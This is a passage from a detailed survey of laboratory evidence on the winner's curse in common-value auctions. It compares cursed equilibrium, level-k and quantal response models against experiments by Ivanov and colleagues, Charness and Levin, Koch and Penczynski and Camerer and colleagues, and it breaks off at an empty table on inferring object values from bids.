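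Six of the seven students in the lowest-bidding group were classified as random L1. Brocas and colleagues thought that these students might be bidding at random between 0 and 150, so they redefined random L0 as bidding that way. This lowered level-k's BIC by about 105 points. They chose the new range after seeing these students' bids, so the better fit needs to be confirmed with new data.

Brocas and colleagues did not estimate QRE either, partly because the 301 possible bids made it too hard to compute. They worked out that it would predict underbidding on average in this auction, because a very high bid can lose money while a very low bid earns nothing at worst. The students' average bids in rounds 3 and 4 were above equilibrium, which counts against QRE as a full explanation.

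## Experiments on whether wrong beliefs about rivals cause the curse

In both cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking, bidders overbid because they hold false beliefs about rivals. But a bidder could know how his rival bids and still suffer the winner's curse. Suppose he knows that the rival always bids 2 more than his signal. To avoid the curse, he has to realise before bidding that if he wins with a bid of 7, the rival's signal must be below 5.

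A bidder may fail to predict the rival's bidding rule, or he may know the rule but fail to consider what winning would imply about the rival's signal. Economists call the second mistake a failure of conditional, or contingent, reasoning. Either mistake can lead him to bid r(x), the value that his own signal suggests. Experimenters have tried to separate the two by telling people how the rival bids, or by removing the rival, and checking whether people still overbid.

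### Bidding against oneself

Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, used the maximum-value auction, where the object is worth the higher of two signals and the equilibrium bid is one's own signal. In Phase I, students at Ohio State University each bid in 11 auctions against other students, receiving each signal from 0 to 10 once. In Phase II, they bid in 11 more auctions against a computer that copied their own Phase I bids. Students were told, for example, that if the computer observed a signal of 4, it would make the bid they had made with a signal of 4. They received no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience.

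The argument against false beliefs as the cause of the curse has five steps:

1. Bidding below one's signal or above 10 never earns more than bidding within those limits, and sometimes earns less.
2. If the rival never bids below his signal, bidding between one's own signal and 10 never earns more than bidding the signal. Overbidding can therefore pay only if the rival sometimes underbids. Cursed and random L1 bidders both believe that he does.
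3. In Phase II, a student who overbid at every signal in Phase I faces a rival who never underbids, so bidding his signal is a best reply.
4. His beliefs in Phase II agree with what he knows about the computer.
5. If beliefs cause overbidding, people who overbid in Phase I should therefore lower their bids in Phase II.

For example, suppose a student bid r(x) in Phase I, as a fully cursed or random L1 bidder would. With a signal of 3, he bid about 5.55. If he repeats this bid in Phase II, he beats the computer when its signal is 0, 1 or 2, and pays between 5 and 5.27 for an object worth 3. Including ties, he loses about 0.69 on average, whereas he would lose nothing by bidding 3. Over all 11 signals, he earns an average of 5 units, worth 50 cents each, if he repeats his old bids, and about 8 if he bids his signals.

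Ivanov and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment. In the second, they showed students a list of their Phase I bids during Phase II, so nobody had to remember them. In the third, they did not allow bids below the signal in either phase. They called a student an overbidder if at least 6 of his 11 bids were more than 0.25 above the signal but no higher than 10.

| Version | Students | Overbidders in Phase I | Of these, still overbidders in Phase II | Of these, mostly at or below signal in Phase II |
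|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Own bids shown | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

Median bids did not fall among the students who overbid in both phases. In the baseline, only 23 percent of their Phase II bids were best replies to their own earlier bids, and the share was 15 percent when they could see those bids. The baseline students in this group gave up an average of 5.62 units of expected profit in Phase II, or about $2.81.

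The rule against low bids also made little difference. It should have discouraged overbidding in Phase I, since every student knew that his rival could not underbid. But the share of overbids was 60.5 percent, compared with 42.8 percent in the other two versions, partly because the rule left students fewer kinds of bid. The average overbid at each signal was almost the same in all versions.

Beliefs could not easily explain some of the other bids either. In the baseline, 31 percent of the students made at least six bids in Phase I that were above 10 or clearly below their signals.

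Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the results cast serious doubt on belief-based explanations, but allowed three exceptions. People may follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as bidding r(x), that only looks like a response to cursed beliefs. They may overlook the connection between bids and signals just as much when the bids are their own. Finally, they may understand the rival's bids but fail to update their estimate of the value when they imagine winning. In the last case, cursed equilibrium could still describe their bids, though not the beliefs behind them.

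### Should the bids have fallen?

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, argue that this conclusion depends on misusing the theory, and that belief-based models are even compatible with some of the observations. Ivanov and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The predictions of each model show how much of the original argument still holds.

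Cursed equilibrium does not predict a fall. If all bidders are equally cursed, each faces rivals who bid as he does, and given his cursed beliefs, his bids are the best reply to theirs. Replacing the rival with a copy of himself leaves his problem unchanged, so he should repeat his bids for any value of χ. Step 4 excludes this by assuming that beliefs match the known facts, but cursed equilibrium assumes that they don't. Camerer and colleagues likewise see no reason why a cursed bidder should suddenly understand the connection between bids and signals when Phase II begins.

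The experiment makes the literal version of cursed equilibrium hard to believe. That version requires a student who saw a list of his own bids rising with his signals to believe that the computer's bids were unrelated to its signals. It is more plausible that he knew they were related but did not use that fact.

Level-k predicts a change, because a student who was L1 in Phase I should reply to his own bids as L2 would. But he need not become a signal bidder. With a signal from 0 to 4, he can bid anything up to 4.99 in Phase II without lowering his expected profit, so he can reply perfectly and still count as an overbidder. The number of people who remain overbidders is therefore a weak test of level-k. The low share of best replies is stronger evidence against level-k, because every bid that ties for the highest expected profit counts as a best reply.

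Other observations fit the belief-based models better than they first appear to. Someone who bid his signals in Phase I can bid any amount above them in Phase II at no cost, and 4 of the 9 signal bidders in the baseline became overbidders or bid mostly above 10. Some bids above 10 are also compatible with false beliefs. In their supplement, Costa-Gomes and Shimoji show that a fully cursed bidder with a signal of 10 is indifferent among all bids above 9.10. An L4 bidder can bid up to the limit of a million at any signal from 5 to 10. But explaining many people this way would require many L4 bidders who happened to choose extreme bids.

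The version without low bids has a similar weakness, because overbidding there costs money only if the rival overbids too. A student who expected his rival to bid the signal exactly could overbid without expecting a loss. The theory therefore predicts less overbidding only if people avoid bids that might lose money, even when they expect no loss.

The argument concerns wrong beliefs, and QRE assumes correct ones. The result is only weak evidence against QRE, because a bidder with low precision makes large errors in both phases, and a precise bidder who stayed near his signals in Phase I loses almost nothing by bidding higher in Phase II. Camerer and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology and also found that median bids barely changed between phases.

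### Buying a company without a seller

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2007) removed the rival. They started from the company-buying game that Holt and Sherman also used, where the company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to its owner. They replaced the company with 100 cards, shown on a screen with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, then the participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, he paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Otherwise he neither paid nor received anything.

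A successful bid of 60 means that the card is worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. The participant receives 45 on average and loses 15. Every positive bid loses money on average, except tiny bids, which roughly break even, so the best choice is to bid zero. The participant doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour, but does have to think about what a successful bid would imply about the card's value.

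Charness and Levin ran this and three related versions with 388 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Most people bid 60 times and saw the result of each bid. The table shows the range of averages across different instructions and orders of play.

| Card values | Best bid | Average bid | Share of best bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 29 to 39 | 8 to 40% |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 63 to 68 | 2 to 3% |
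| 0 or 99 | 0 | 36 to 60 | 30 to 59% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 52 to 55 | 49 to 58% |

The second version addresses the objection that people avoid bidding zero because it is boring, since its best bid earns money. People still bid far more than that. Their average bids are above 60, where bids lose money on average, so they produce the winner's curse even in the strict sense. More detailed instructions raised the share of zero bids by 18 or 19 percentage points in the first version, but behaviour changed little over 30 rounds.

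Cursed equilibrium and level-k make no direct predictions for a game without other players. Eyster and Rabin suggest a looser reading, in which a cursed person does not think through why higher offers succeed more often. Treating the computer as the seller gives a fully cursed bid of 37.5 for values from 0 to 100, and 62.5 for values from 20 to 120. Both are close to the average bids.

The versions with two values contradict this reading. When the cards are worth 0 or 99, a fully cursed person thinks that any card he obtains is worth 74.25 to him on average. He expects to lose 24.75 by bidding 99, which always succeeds, and to earn about 37 by bidding 0, which succeeds half the time. He therefore bids 0, which is correct, but between 41 and 70 percent of the actual bids were above zero.

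Level-k does worse if the imagined seller is random. L1 then expects every bid to have the same chance of success and bids the lowest amount in all four versions. Crawford and Iriberri answer that something like level-k may still describe first reactions to problems that are hard in the same way as predicting other people. This is possible, but the model would need a new L0 for each such problem.

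These bids are also evidence against QRE, which in a one-person decision predicts only that people choose better options more often. With cards worth 0 or 99, a bid of 10 loses 5 on average, because it succeeds only when the card is worthless. A bid of 99 loses 24.75 on average, more than any whole-number bid from 1 to 49, so each of those bids should be more common than 99 in any regular QRE. But 82.5 percent of bids were 0, 99 or 100 with the shorter instructions, and 90.8 percent with the longer ones. People seem to have ruled out intermediate bids as pointless, and then often chosen wrongly between 0 and 99. Such errors depend on how people reason as well as on how much they lose by making them.

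A taste for gambling could explain some of the bids of 99, which win 49.5 or lose 99 with equal probability. To check this, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people a choice among four lotteries equivalent to bids in the two-value versions. Of the 46 people whose lotteries used values of 0 and 99, 39 chose the one matching the best bid, as did 30 of the 40 whose lotteries used 20 and 119. Participants chose well more often when they didn't have to work out what each bid would lead to, so most of the high bids in the card games probably came from mistakes rather than a taste for gambling.

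Ivanov and colleagues point out that the experiment had no comparison group with a human seller, so it cannot show whether false beliefs make the curse worse. They also note that the curse in common-value auctions might have different causes from the curse in this game.

### Separating conditional reasoning from belief formation

Koch and Penczynski (2015), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning & Belief Formation*, varied the difficulty of both conditional reasoning and belief formation in an experiment with 182 people in Mannheim. They used a first-price auction with two bidders, in which one signal is 3 above the object's value and the other is 3 below. Neither bidder knows which signal he has. Each can bid anywhere from 8 below his signal to 8 above it. In equilibrium, each bids x − 8, where x is his signal, so the bidder with the high signal wins and earns 5.

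If the two bids, each measured relative to the bidder's own signal, are less than 6 apart, the bidder with the higher signal wins. He must then have overestimated the value, but he has to work this out himself. In a transformed version of the game, Koch and Penczynski removed the signals and told both players the object's two possible values, which were 6 apart. The rules stated that if the bids were less than 6 apart, each player had an equal chance of winning and the winner would receive the lower value. A player who bid at least 6 more than the other won for certain and was equally likely to receive either value. Any pair of relative bids gave the same expected payoffs as in the auction.

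To make it easy for people to form beliefs about their opponent, Koch and Penczynski also had them play against a computer that they knew would bid exactly its signal or, in the transformed game, the average of the two possible values. The best reply is to bid 5.99 less. The table compares 50 people who started with the auction and 46 who started with the transformed game. Both groups faced another person first and the computer second.

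| | Auction | Transformed game |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a person** | | |
| Average bid relative to signal or average value | −1.80 | −4.00 |
| Average payoff | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| Winners who lost money | 61% | 32% |
| **Against the computer** | | |
| Average bid relative to signal or average value | −3.37 | −5.00 |
| Average payoff | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Winners who lost money | 45% | 13% |

Bids against a person fell by 2.20 when the rules removed the need for conditional reasoning, and bids in the auction fell by 1.57 when people knew how the rival would bid. Both changes reduced the curse, but neither eliminated it. Koch and Penczynski conclude that conditional reasoning is at least as important an obstacle as forming beliefs. Their result disagrees in part with that of Ivanov and colleagues, whose students did not lower their bids when they knew how their rival would bid, possibly because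 a rival who always bids his signal is easier to think about than one who follows a list of the student's own bids.

The second comparison could also reflect practice, because the same people faced the computer after the human rival. A separate group faced the computer first and bid 2.83 below their signals in the auction. Their bids were significantly lower than those of the group that faced a person first, who bid 1.80 below their signals, so practice does not explain the whole difference. The computer-first group then bid 2.60 below their signals against other people, but this was not significantly different from the other group's 1.80 (rank test, p = 0.17).

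The transformation removed private information as well as the need for conditional reasoning. Koch and Penczynski argue that removing private information does not matter because, in a pilot session, the few people who thought about their rivals ignored the size of the rival's signal.

All three models have trouble explaining the gap between the two games. Koch and Penczynski expected any equilibrium model without correct conditioning to predict it, but Eyster and Rabin's formula gives a bid of x − 8 in the auction for every χ. A fully cursed bidder makes this same bid but overestimates his profit, because he thinks the object is worth x instead of x − 3 when he wins. No L1 or L2 bidder bids above x − 5.99, whether he starts from a random or a truthful L0, but 72 percent of people in the auction bid above x − 3. QRE can allow such bids as errors, but since expected payoffs are the same in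 both games, it predicts different bids only if people are more precise in the transformed game. That is plausible for an easier game, but QRE does not explain why conditional reasoning makes people less precise.

### Events that have not happened yet

In Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment, people knew how the computer voters behaved, so they didn't have to predict it. The mistakes they made when they had to imagine the votes therefore came from failing to condition on an event that had not happened.

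Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa suggested in 2017 that uncertainty itself is part of the difficulty. In the usual company problem, the buyer names a price without knowing whether the company has a high or a low value. In their version, the buyer offers the same price to two companies, one of each value. With Charness and Levin's values of 20 and 119, a price of 20 buys only the cheaper company and earns 10. A price of 119 buys both, gaining 59.5 on one and losing 89 on the other. The arithmetic is the same in both problems, apart from dividing by two when the value is uncertain, but people chose the best price much more often when both companies were certain to be there. The difficulty therefore cannot lie only in the calculations.

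Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle*, found that overbidding also depends on what bidders are uncertain about. They auctioned lottery tickets whose prize was of uncertain size (common value) or whose chance of winning was uncertain (common probability). The two auctions pose the same strategic problem, but people overbid in the common-value auction and bid close to equilibrium in the common-probability auction. In another experiment, people who only had to price the tickets valued those with uncertain prizes at close to their expected payoff, while bidders in the auction expected the same tickets to pay substantially more.

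All three models predict the same behavior in these two auctions. A cursed bidder should neglect the connection between bids and signals in both, a random L1 should expect random bids in both, and equal payoffs should lead to equal errors. A general inability to condition on winning would not explain the difference either, because bidders need to condition on winning in both. Competition seems to distort people's estimates of an uncertain prize in a way that it does not distort their estimates of an uncertain chance.

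Cohen and Li's interpretation of χ as overreliance on one's own information fits the students who kept overbidding against their own bids. But the formula still wrongly predicts that fully cursed people will choose correctly in Charness and Levin's two-value games and overbid in the common-probability auction. An estimate of χ from common-value bids therefore measures how far bidders adjust for winning in that particular auction. An analyst cannot assume that it also describes their beliefs, or their choices in a different problem.

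## Quantal response joined to each belief model in the maximum-value auction

Ivanov and colleagues tested cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking on the assumption that bidders best-respond exactly to their beliefs. Camerer and colleagues asked whether these theories do better if bidders also make errors, with the logit rule making more costly errors rarer. They ran the maximum-value auction again, in which the object is worth the higher of two signals, and fitted three models to the bids: quantal response alone, quantal response with cursed beliefs, and quantal response with level-k beliefs.

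### The Caltech bids

The 46 students at the California Institute of Technology followed the same procedure as the students in Ohio, bidding first against one another and then against a computer that copied their own earlier bids, which they could see. Each phase produced 506 bids. The students earned $25.42 on average, and none lost money on the auctions overall.

The median bids stay between about 3 and 5 for signals below 5. For higher signals, they rise with the signal and lie slightly above it. Students varied a good deal around these medians. Someone who always bids his signal has an average bid of 5, but about a quarter of the students averaged less than that, and 41 percent averaged more than 6. Camerer and colleagues therefore fitted each model twice, once with the same precision λ for everybody and once with a separate λ for each student.

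Without decision errors, each model gives the data a likelihood of zero, because many of the 506 bids are not best replies under any of the models.

### Payoffs taken from the bids

Instead of solving for the equilibrium, Camerer and colleagues calculated expected payoffs from the actual bids, a shortcut they took from Bajari and Hortaçsu. It assumes that bidders know how often their rivals make each bid. For a person with signal s who considers bidding b, the calculation has four steps:

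1. Take the share of all Phase I bids that are below b. This is his chance of winning outright.
2. Average the object's value, which is the higher of s and the rival's signal, over the cases where the rival bid less than b.
3. Subtract the average of those lower bids, which is the price he expects to pay.
4. Do the same for rival bids equal to b, and count the result at half weight because a coin toss settles ties.

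The median Phase I bid was 5.1, so a bid just above that wins about half the time. A bidder with a signal of 0 who bids above everyone else always wins, and pays the average bid of 6.3 for an object worth 5 on average. The most reckless bid possible therefore loses only about 1.3 units, or 65 cents, on average.

Cursed beliefs change only the second step. A fully cursed bidder with a signal of 3 values the object at 5.55 no matter which rivals he beats.

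The shortcut does not work for level-k, because an L1 bidder who knew the real distribution of bids and signals would no longer be L1. Camerer and colleagues instead calculated each level's payoffs against the noisy bids of the level below, starting from a random L0. The exact model left open how L2 chooses among equally profitable bids, but the logit rule gives them all the same probability.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the fits of quantal response alone and of the cursed model use the Phase I bids both to set the bidders' beliefs and to judge the predictions. Neither model is penalised if its predicted bids differ from the bids it assumes people expected. Level-k derives its beliefs from random bidding and a few parameters, which makes a good fit harder to achieve.

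### The fits

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the Phase I bids, so lower numbers mean a better fit. The parameter τ sets the average level of reasoning in the level-k model.

| Beliefs added to quantal response | Fit, one λ for all | Fit, own λ for each | Belief parameter (one λ; own λ) | Common λ | Median own λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct beliefs) | 1447.8 | 1317.6 | – | 3.59 | 5.12 |
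| Cursed | 1440.4 | 1289.7 | χ = 0.1; 0.2 | 3.66 | 6.55 |
| Level-k | 1346.3 | 1280.9 | τ = 2.7; 4 | 12.93 | 11.06 |

These totals are easier to read as the probability that a model gives to a typical bid. Random choice among the categories into which Camerer and colleagues sorted the bids would give each bid a probability of 2.9 percent. With a separate λ for each student, quantal response alone gives 7.4 percent, the cursed model 7.8 percent and level-k 8.0 percent. The observed frequencies at each signal give 16.4 percent, the highest probability any theory could give.

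Separate λs improve every model significantly. Cursedness also improves the fit significantly, but Camerer and colleagues say it seems to play a relatively minor role. The estimates of χ are much lower than the same bids would give without allowing for errors. A cursed bidder who makes no errors bids 5χ with a signal of 0, so a bid of 3 at that signal implies a χ of 0.6. In the combined model, errors that barely reduce a bidder's expected payoff already explain much of the overbidding at low signals, which leaves little for χ to explain.

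Level-k with one λ for everyone fits surprisingly well. It has only two parameters, λ and τ, but comes fairly close to the fit of quantal response with 46 separate λs. It therefore has the best BIC, at 2,700 against 2,742 for level-k with separate λs (lower is better). Camerer and colleagues based the BIC penalty on the number of people. Using the number of bids, as Crawford and Iriberri did, would have widened its lead from about 41 points to about 149.

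Part of this success may come from the random L0 type, which makes up 9 percent of the population in the simple version. L0 can account for stray bids that would otherwise lower the λ estimated for everyone. Camerer and colleagues did not fit a quantal response model that included a share of purely random bidders, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from levels of reasoning.

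### How weakly the bids separate the models

With separate λs, level-k fits best, but it leads the cursed model by only 8.8 points, which is less than 2 percent per bid. Camerer and colleagues compared the two with Vuong's test, which measures one model's average advantage against how much that advantage varies. The statistic was 0.73, below the 1.96 or so needed for significance, and a gap at least that large would occur nearly half the time if the two models were equally good. Level-k did fit significantly better than quantal response alone, with a statistic of 3.19.

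The results for individuals are even less decisive. Camerer and colleagues assigned a student to a model only if it fitted his bids significantly better than the other two.

| Model that fits a student's bids best | Students |
|---|---|
| Quantal response with cursed beliefs | 8 |
| Quantal response alone | 5 |
| Quantal response with level-k beliefs | 2 |
| No clear winner | 31 |

Level-k has the best total fit, but it is the clear best fit for the fewest students. At a stricter significance level, the number of students with no clear best fit rises to 38. Eleven bids per student are not enough to show what most of them believed about their rivals.

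The estimated mix of levels is also unusual. With separate λs, 45 percent of the students are L3, the highest level that Camerer and colleagues allowed, and only 17 percent are L1. In Crawford and Iriberri's estimates, random L1 was the largest group in two of the three auctions. L3 fits well here because its best bids already have the hockey-stick shape, rising only from 2.50 to 4.17 for signals 0 to 4 and then equalling the signal. The larger share of L3 may therefore reflect the shape of these bids more than the number of steps of reasoning people took.

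### One set of bids, three levels of precision

The common λ is 3.59 with correct beliefs, 3.66 with cursed beliefs and 12.93 with level-k beliefs. If a bidder expects one bid to earn one unit less than another, that bid is about 36 times less likely at a λ of 3.59 and more than 400,000 times less likely at 12.93. All three estimates come from the same bids, so how careful the students appear depends on what the analyst assumes they believed.

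The gap has at least two causes. L0 accounts for some of the worst bids, so the other types can be more precise. Level-k bidders also expect different payoffs. L1 believes his rival's bid is unrelated to the rival's signal, so he misses the main danger of overbidding, and a bid that loses money may look like a good choice to him.

The estimated λ still depends on the belief model when each student has a separate one. A quarter of the students have a λ above 8.70 under quantal response alone, and a quarter have one above 47.51 under level-k. A person with a λ of 8.70 is about 2.4 times as likely to choose his best bid as one he expects to earn a tenth of a unit less. With a λ of 47.51, he is about 116 times as likely to choose the best bid, which makes him close to a perfect maximiser of his expected payoff, though he calculates that payoff from false beliefs.

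### Forecasting bids against oneself

Camerer and colleagues then forecast Phase II without fitting the models to any Phase II bids. They kept each student's λ from Phase I and recalculated his expected payoffs using his own 11 Phase I bids in place of everyone's. In the cursed model, they also kept χ.

Level-k makes no forecast of its own for Phase II. Students know the computer's bids, so each faces a one-person decision, and Camerer and colleagues accept Costa-Gomes and Shimoji's point that level-k theory does not apply to it. The parameter τ drops out, and the forecast labelled level-k is an ordinary quantal response forecast with correct beliefs that takes its λs from the level-k model. Those λs describe how strongly people respond to the payoffs that level-k bidders imagine, and they may not respond equally strongly to the real ones. Even if the forecast is accurate, that would not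 support level-k's account of beliefs.

All three forecasts have the hockey-stick shape and correctly predict no general fall in bids from Phase I to Phase II, but at some signals they are higher than the actual median bids. Camerer and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to students who bid almost exactly their signals in Phase I. When such a student bids against those earlier bids, every bid at or above the signal earns the same, so the logit rule makes them all equally likely. For a student who always bid exactly the signal in Phase I and now has a signal of 3, the rule puts roughly half the probability on bids above 10, the most the object can be worth. Only 12 of the students' 1,012 bids in the two phases were that high.

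The problem extends beyond the logit formula. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) note in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that if errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, two options with equal payoffs must be equally likely to be chosen. Signal bidders do not seem to choose this way. In the two Ohio versions that allowed low bids, 10 of the 16 people who mostly bid their signals in Phase I did so again in Phase II, although higher bids would have cost them nothing.

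Camerer and colleagues also compared the forecasts of quantal response alone with those of a model in which people reply almost perfectly to their own earlier bids (λ = 70). Quantal response alone did better by more than 20 log-likelihood points for 36 of the 46 students. For the other ten, the other model did as well or slightly better.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because near-perfect replies predicted every student's bids worse than random guessing would have. Guessing would score about −39 on one person's 11 bids, while near-perfect replies scored between −60 and −513 across the 36 students. The forecasts scored between −28 and −63, so they too were worse than guessing for at least one student. A harder benchmark would have been the forecast that people repeat their Phase I bids with some scatter, but Camerer and colleagues did not report it.

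Phase II does test the assumption that a person's precision stays the same when his payoffs change. Haile and colleagues showed that assumptions of this kind make QRE testable across games. But the Phase II test is weak, because the models predict little change, and so does any theory in which people stick to their habits.

### The Ohio bids

Camerer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the bids of 108 Ohio students from the two versions that allowed bids below the signal. These 1,188 Phase I bids were much more extreme than the Caltech bids, although the rules, instructions and software were the same. The median bid was 7.0, compared with 5.1 at Caltech. About 27 percent of the students bid 100 or more at least once, and about 2.3 percent of all bids were exactly one million, the highest bid allowed. These large bids raised the average to 36,679, compared with 6.3 at Caltech.

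| Beliefs added to quantal response | Fit, own λ for each | Belief parameter | Median own λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct beliefs) | 3582.0 | – | 1.30 |
| Cursed | 3549.6 | χ = 0.5 | 1.53 |
| Level-k | 3525.8 | τ = 2.9 | 1.88 |

The models rank in the same order as before, and the gaps between them are again small. The estimate of χ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so a single χ does not describe both groups, even in the same auction. Either the Ohio students neglected more of the information that winning gives, or overbidding with another cause raised the estimate.

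When Camerer and colleagues fitted quantal response alone, with the same λ for all the Ohio students, they estimated λ to be exactly 0. At that value the model treats choices as purely random, so it explains nothing about the bids, and an analyst who took the estimate literally could learn nothing from them about what the students wanted.

The estimate is driven by the million-unit bids, so it does not mean that the typical student bid at random. Judging by the averages Camerer and colleagues report, someone who bid a million against this group would lose about 25,000 units per auction, because he would sometimes have to pay another student's enormous bid. Even with a λ of 0.001, he would be tens of billions of times less likely to make that bid than one that breaks even, yet 27 of the bids were that high. At the same λ, a 5-unit difference in expected payoff between two ordinary bids would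 change their relative probability by only half a percent. Even a λ this small therefore makes the extreme bids almost impossible without noticeably improving the fit to the others. With separate λs, only the extreme bidders get values near 0.

The calculation may also overstate that loss. It counts losses in full, but a student whose losses exceeded his starting balance of 10 units and his other earnings still received his $5 show-up fee. If students understood this, a bid of a million would have cost them far less than the calculation assumes. Allowing for this limit on losses would probably give a higher estimate of λ from the same bids.

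### Does quantal response rescue the belief models?

In the working paper, Camerer and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse in this auction is "plausibly attributable to limits on strategic thinking combined with quantal response". The published article says that exact best-reply models fail badly, models with quantal response succeed, and mistaken beliefs are a significant factor in both groups of students.

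The results answer part of the objection by Ivanov and colleagues, who assumed that people best respond to their beliefs without error. But quantal response does not always succeed, since the version with one λ failed in the Ohio data.

Adding logit errors would keep any theory, including ordinary equilibrium, from having a likelihood of zero, so the belief models are supported only if mistaken beliefs explain something that errors alone cannot. Camerer and colleagues use a scale on which random choice scores 0 and the observed frequencies score 1. With separate λs, quantal response alone scores 0.54 for the Caltech bids, and adding either kind of mistaken belief raises this to between 0.58 and 0.59. The improvement is statistically significant, but most of the fit comes from errors and from differences in how precise people are. We also cannot tell from the data which mistaken belief people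 held.

Some of the bidding attributed to error in these models may not be random. Logit errors are independent from one bid to the next, so a person's mistakes in Phase I should help predict his mistakes in Phase II only by showing how precise he is. Yet 10 of the 15 Ohio students who mostly bid above 10 in Phase I did so again in Phase II. A low λ can explain why these students bid badly in both phases, but a habit or a misunderstanding of the second-price rule would more directly explain why they repeated the same mistake.

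## What the object was worth: values inferred from common-value bids under each model

In the comparisons so far, the analyst knew every bidder's signal. Outside the laboratory he usually sees only the bids. To estimate what the object was worth, he must infer the signal behind each bid from a model of bidding and then average the signals, which in the Kagel–Levin auction equal the object's value on average.

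### One average bid, five values

Suppose the bids from many second-price auctions of this kind average 100, and each auction has six bidders and a signal interval 24 wide. The bid formulas from the earlier sections then give a different value for the object under each model.

| Assumed model | Bid on a signal of x | Average value inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Random L2 or truthful L1 | x − 9.6 | 109.6 |
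| Equilibrium | x − 8 | 108 |
| Cursed, χ = 0.5 | x − 4 | 104 |
| Fully cursed or random L1 | x | 100 |
| Truthful L2 | x + 8.5 | 91.5 |

The more a model assumes that bidders subtracted from their signals, the more the analyst has to add back.

He cannot learn which row is right from more auctions of the same size. In every row, each bid equals the bidder's signal plus or minus a constant, so under every model the six bids in an auction are spread over an interval 24 wide, and the gaps between them equal the gaps between the signals. If objects are worth 108 on average and bidders adjust correctly, the bids have the same distribution as if objects are worth 100 and bidders don't adjust.

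The bids could also reflect private values. If each bidder bid what the object was worth to him, the average value would again be 100, but the six bidders would have different values instead of one common value. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) cites Laffont and Vuong's general result that, with a fixed number of potential bidders, bids alone are not enough to distinguish common values from private values that tend to be high or low together.

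The shape of the distribution does help if the bidders differ. If half are fully cursed and half bid as in equilibrium, two bids in the same auction can be up to 32 apart, and the analyst can see two groups about 8 apart. But the pattern would be almost the same if the lower group were random L1 and the higher group truthful L2. The lower group's bids are 8 below its signals in the first case and equal to them in the second, so the inferred value still differs by about 8.

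### Adding rivals

The models make different predictions about how bids change with the number of bidders. The next table gives the average bid relative to the object's value, again with a = 24.

| Assumed model | 3 bidders | 4 bidders | 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Cursed, χ = 0.1 | −3.6 | −5.4 | −7.2 |
| Cursed, χ = 0.5 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Fully cursed or random L1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
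| Random L2 | −6 | −8 | −9.6 |

If the average value is the same at every auction size, the analyst can compare average bids across sizes without knowing that value. A fall of 4 in the average bid from three bidders to six points to equilibrium, and no fall points to full cursedness or random L1.

Comparing auctions of two sizes does not always distinguish the models. If bids average 103.6 with three bidders and 100 with six, the fall of 3.6 fits both a χ of 0.1, which implies a value of 107.2, and random L2, which implies 109.6. Auctions with four bidders can separate them, because the average bid would be 101.8 under a χ of 0.1 and 101.6 under random L2. For any χ below 1, half of the fall between three and six bidders comes between three and four, compared with five-ninths for random L2.

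A difference of 0.2 is hard to detect. If the object's value varies between auctions with a standard deviation of 20, the analyst needs about 62,000 auctions of each size before the difference is twice its standard error. Using auctions with 20 bidders instead of 4 widens the difference to about 0.75, so the analyst needs only about 13,000. Changing the width of the signal interval works even better. If the interval narrows from 24 to 12 with six bidders, average bids should rise by 3.6 under a χ of 0.1 and by 4.8 under random L2. The analyst can infer the width from the spread of the bids.

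All of these comparisons depend on assumptions that bids alone cannot confirm:

- Objects are worth the same on average whatever the number of bidders or the width of the interval.
- Bidders know how many rivals they have.
- χ, or the mix of level-k types, does not change with the size of the auction.
- Signals follow the distribution that the analyst assumes.
- Bidders want only the money. If equilibrium bidders also got a pleasure worth 5 from winning, the comparison would not reveal it, and the analyst would infer a value of 108 when the object was worth 103.

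### Inverting a quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium is missing from both tables because it gives no formula that the analyst could invert. Each bidder's errors depend on everyone else's, so the analyst has to solve for all the bid probabilities together, by computer:

1. Choose a precision λ and a list of possible bids, measured as distances above or below the signal. Away from the ends of the range the problem is then the same at every signal, so he needs to solve it only once.
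2. Guess how often rivals make each of these bids, and calculate the expected payoff of every bid against them.
3. Apply the logit rule to the payoffs to get new probabilities, and adjust the guess until it matches the result.
4. Calculate how far the average bid is from the object's value, and correct the observed average of 100 by that amount.

The inferred value should approach the equilibrium value of 108 when λ is very high. At λ = 0, the bids contain no information about the value. In between, the inferred value depends on λ and on the list of bids. Overbidding costs little under second-price rules, so errors probably raise the average bid, and the inferred value is probably below 108.

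The analyst also has to estimate λ from the same bids. Errors and a wider signal interval both spread bids out, and the size of the value adjustment depends on the interval's width. The analyst cannot use Camerer and colleagues' shortcut, because it requires knowing the signal behind each bid.

### A check against known values

Christensen's (2008) experiment at the University of Bergen, reported in *Cursed Equilibrium Revisited*, provides real bids for testing the inversion. In it, 32 economics students bid in first-price Kagel–Levin auctions, in groups of four and groups of eight. The signal interval was 50 kroner wide, so the equilibrium bid is x − 25. A fully cursed bidder bids x − 12.5 in a group of four and x − 6.25 in a group of eight. The table compares the values an analyst would infer from the average bid alone with the actual average value. It excludes auctions with signals near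 the ends of the range.

| Session and group size | Average bid | Value inferred from equilibrium | Value inferred from full cursedness | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
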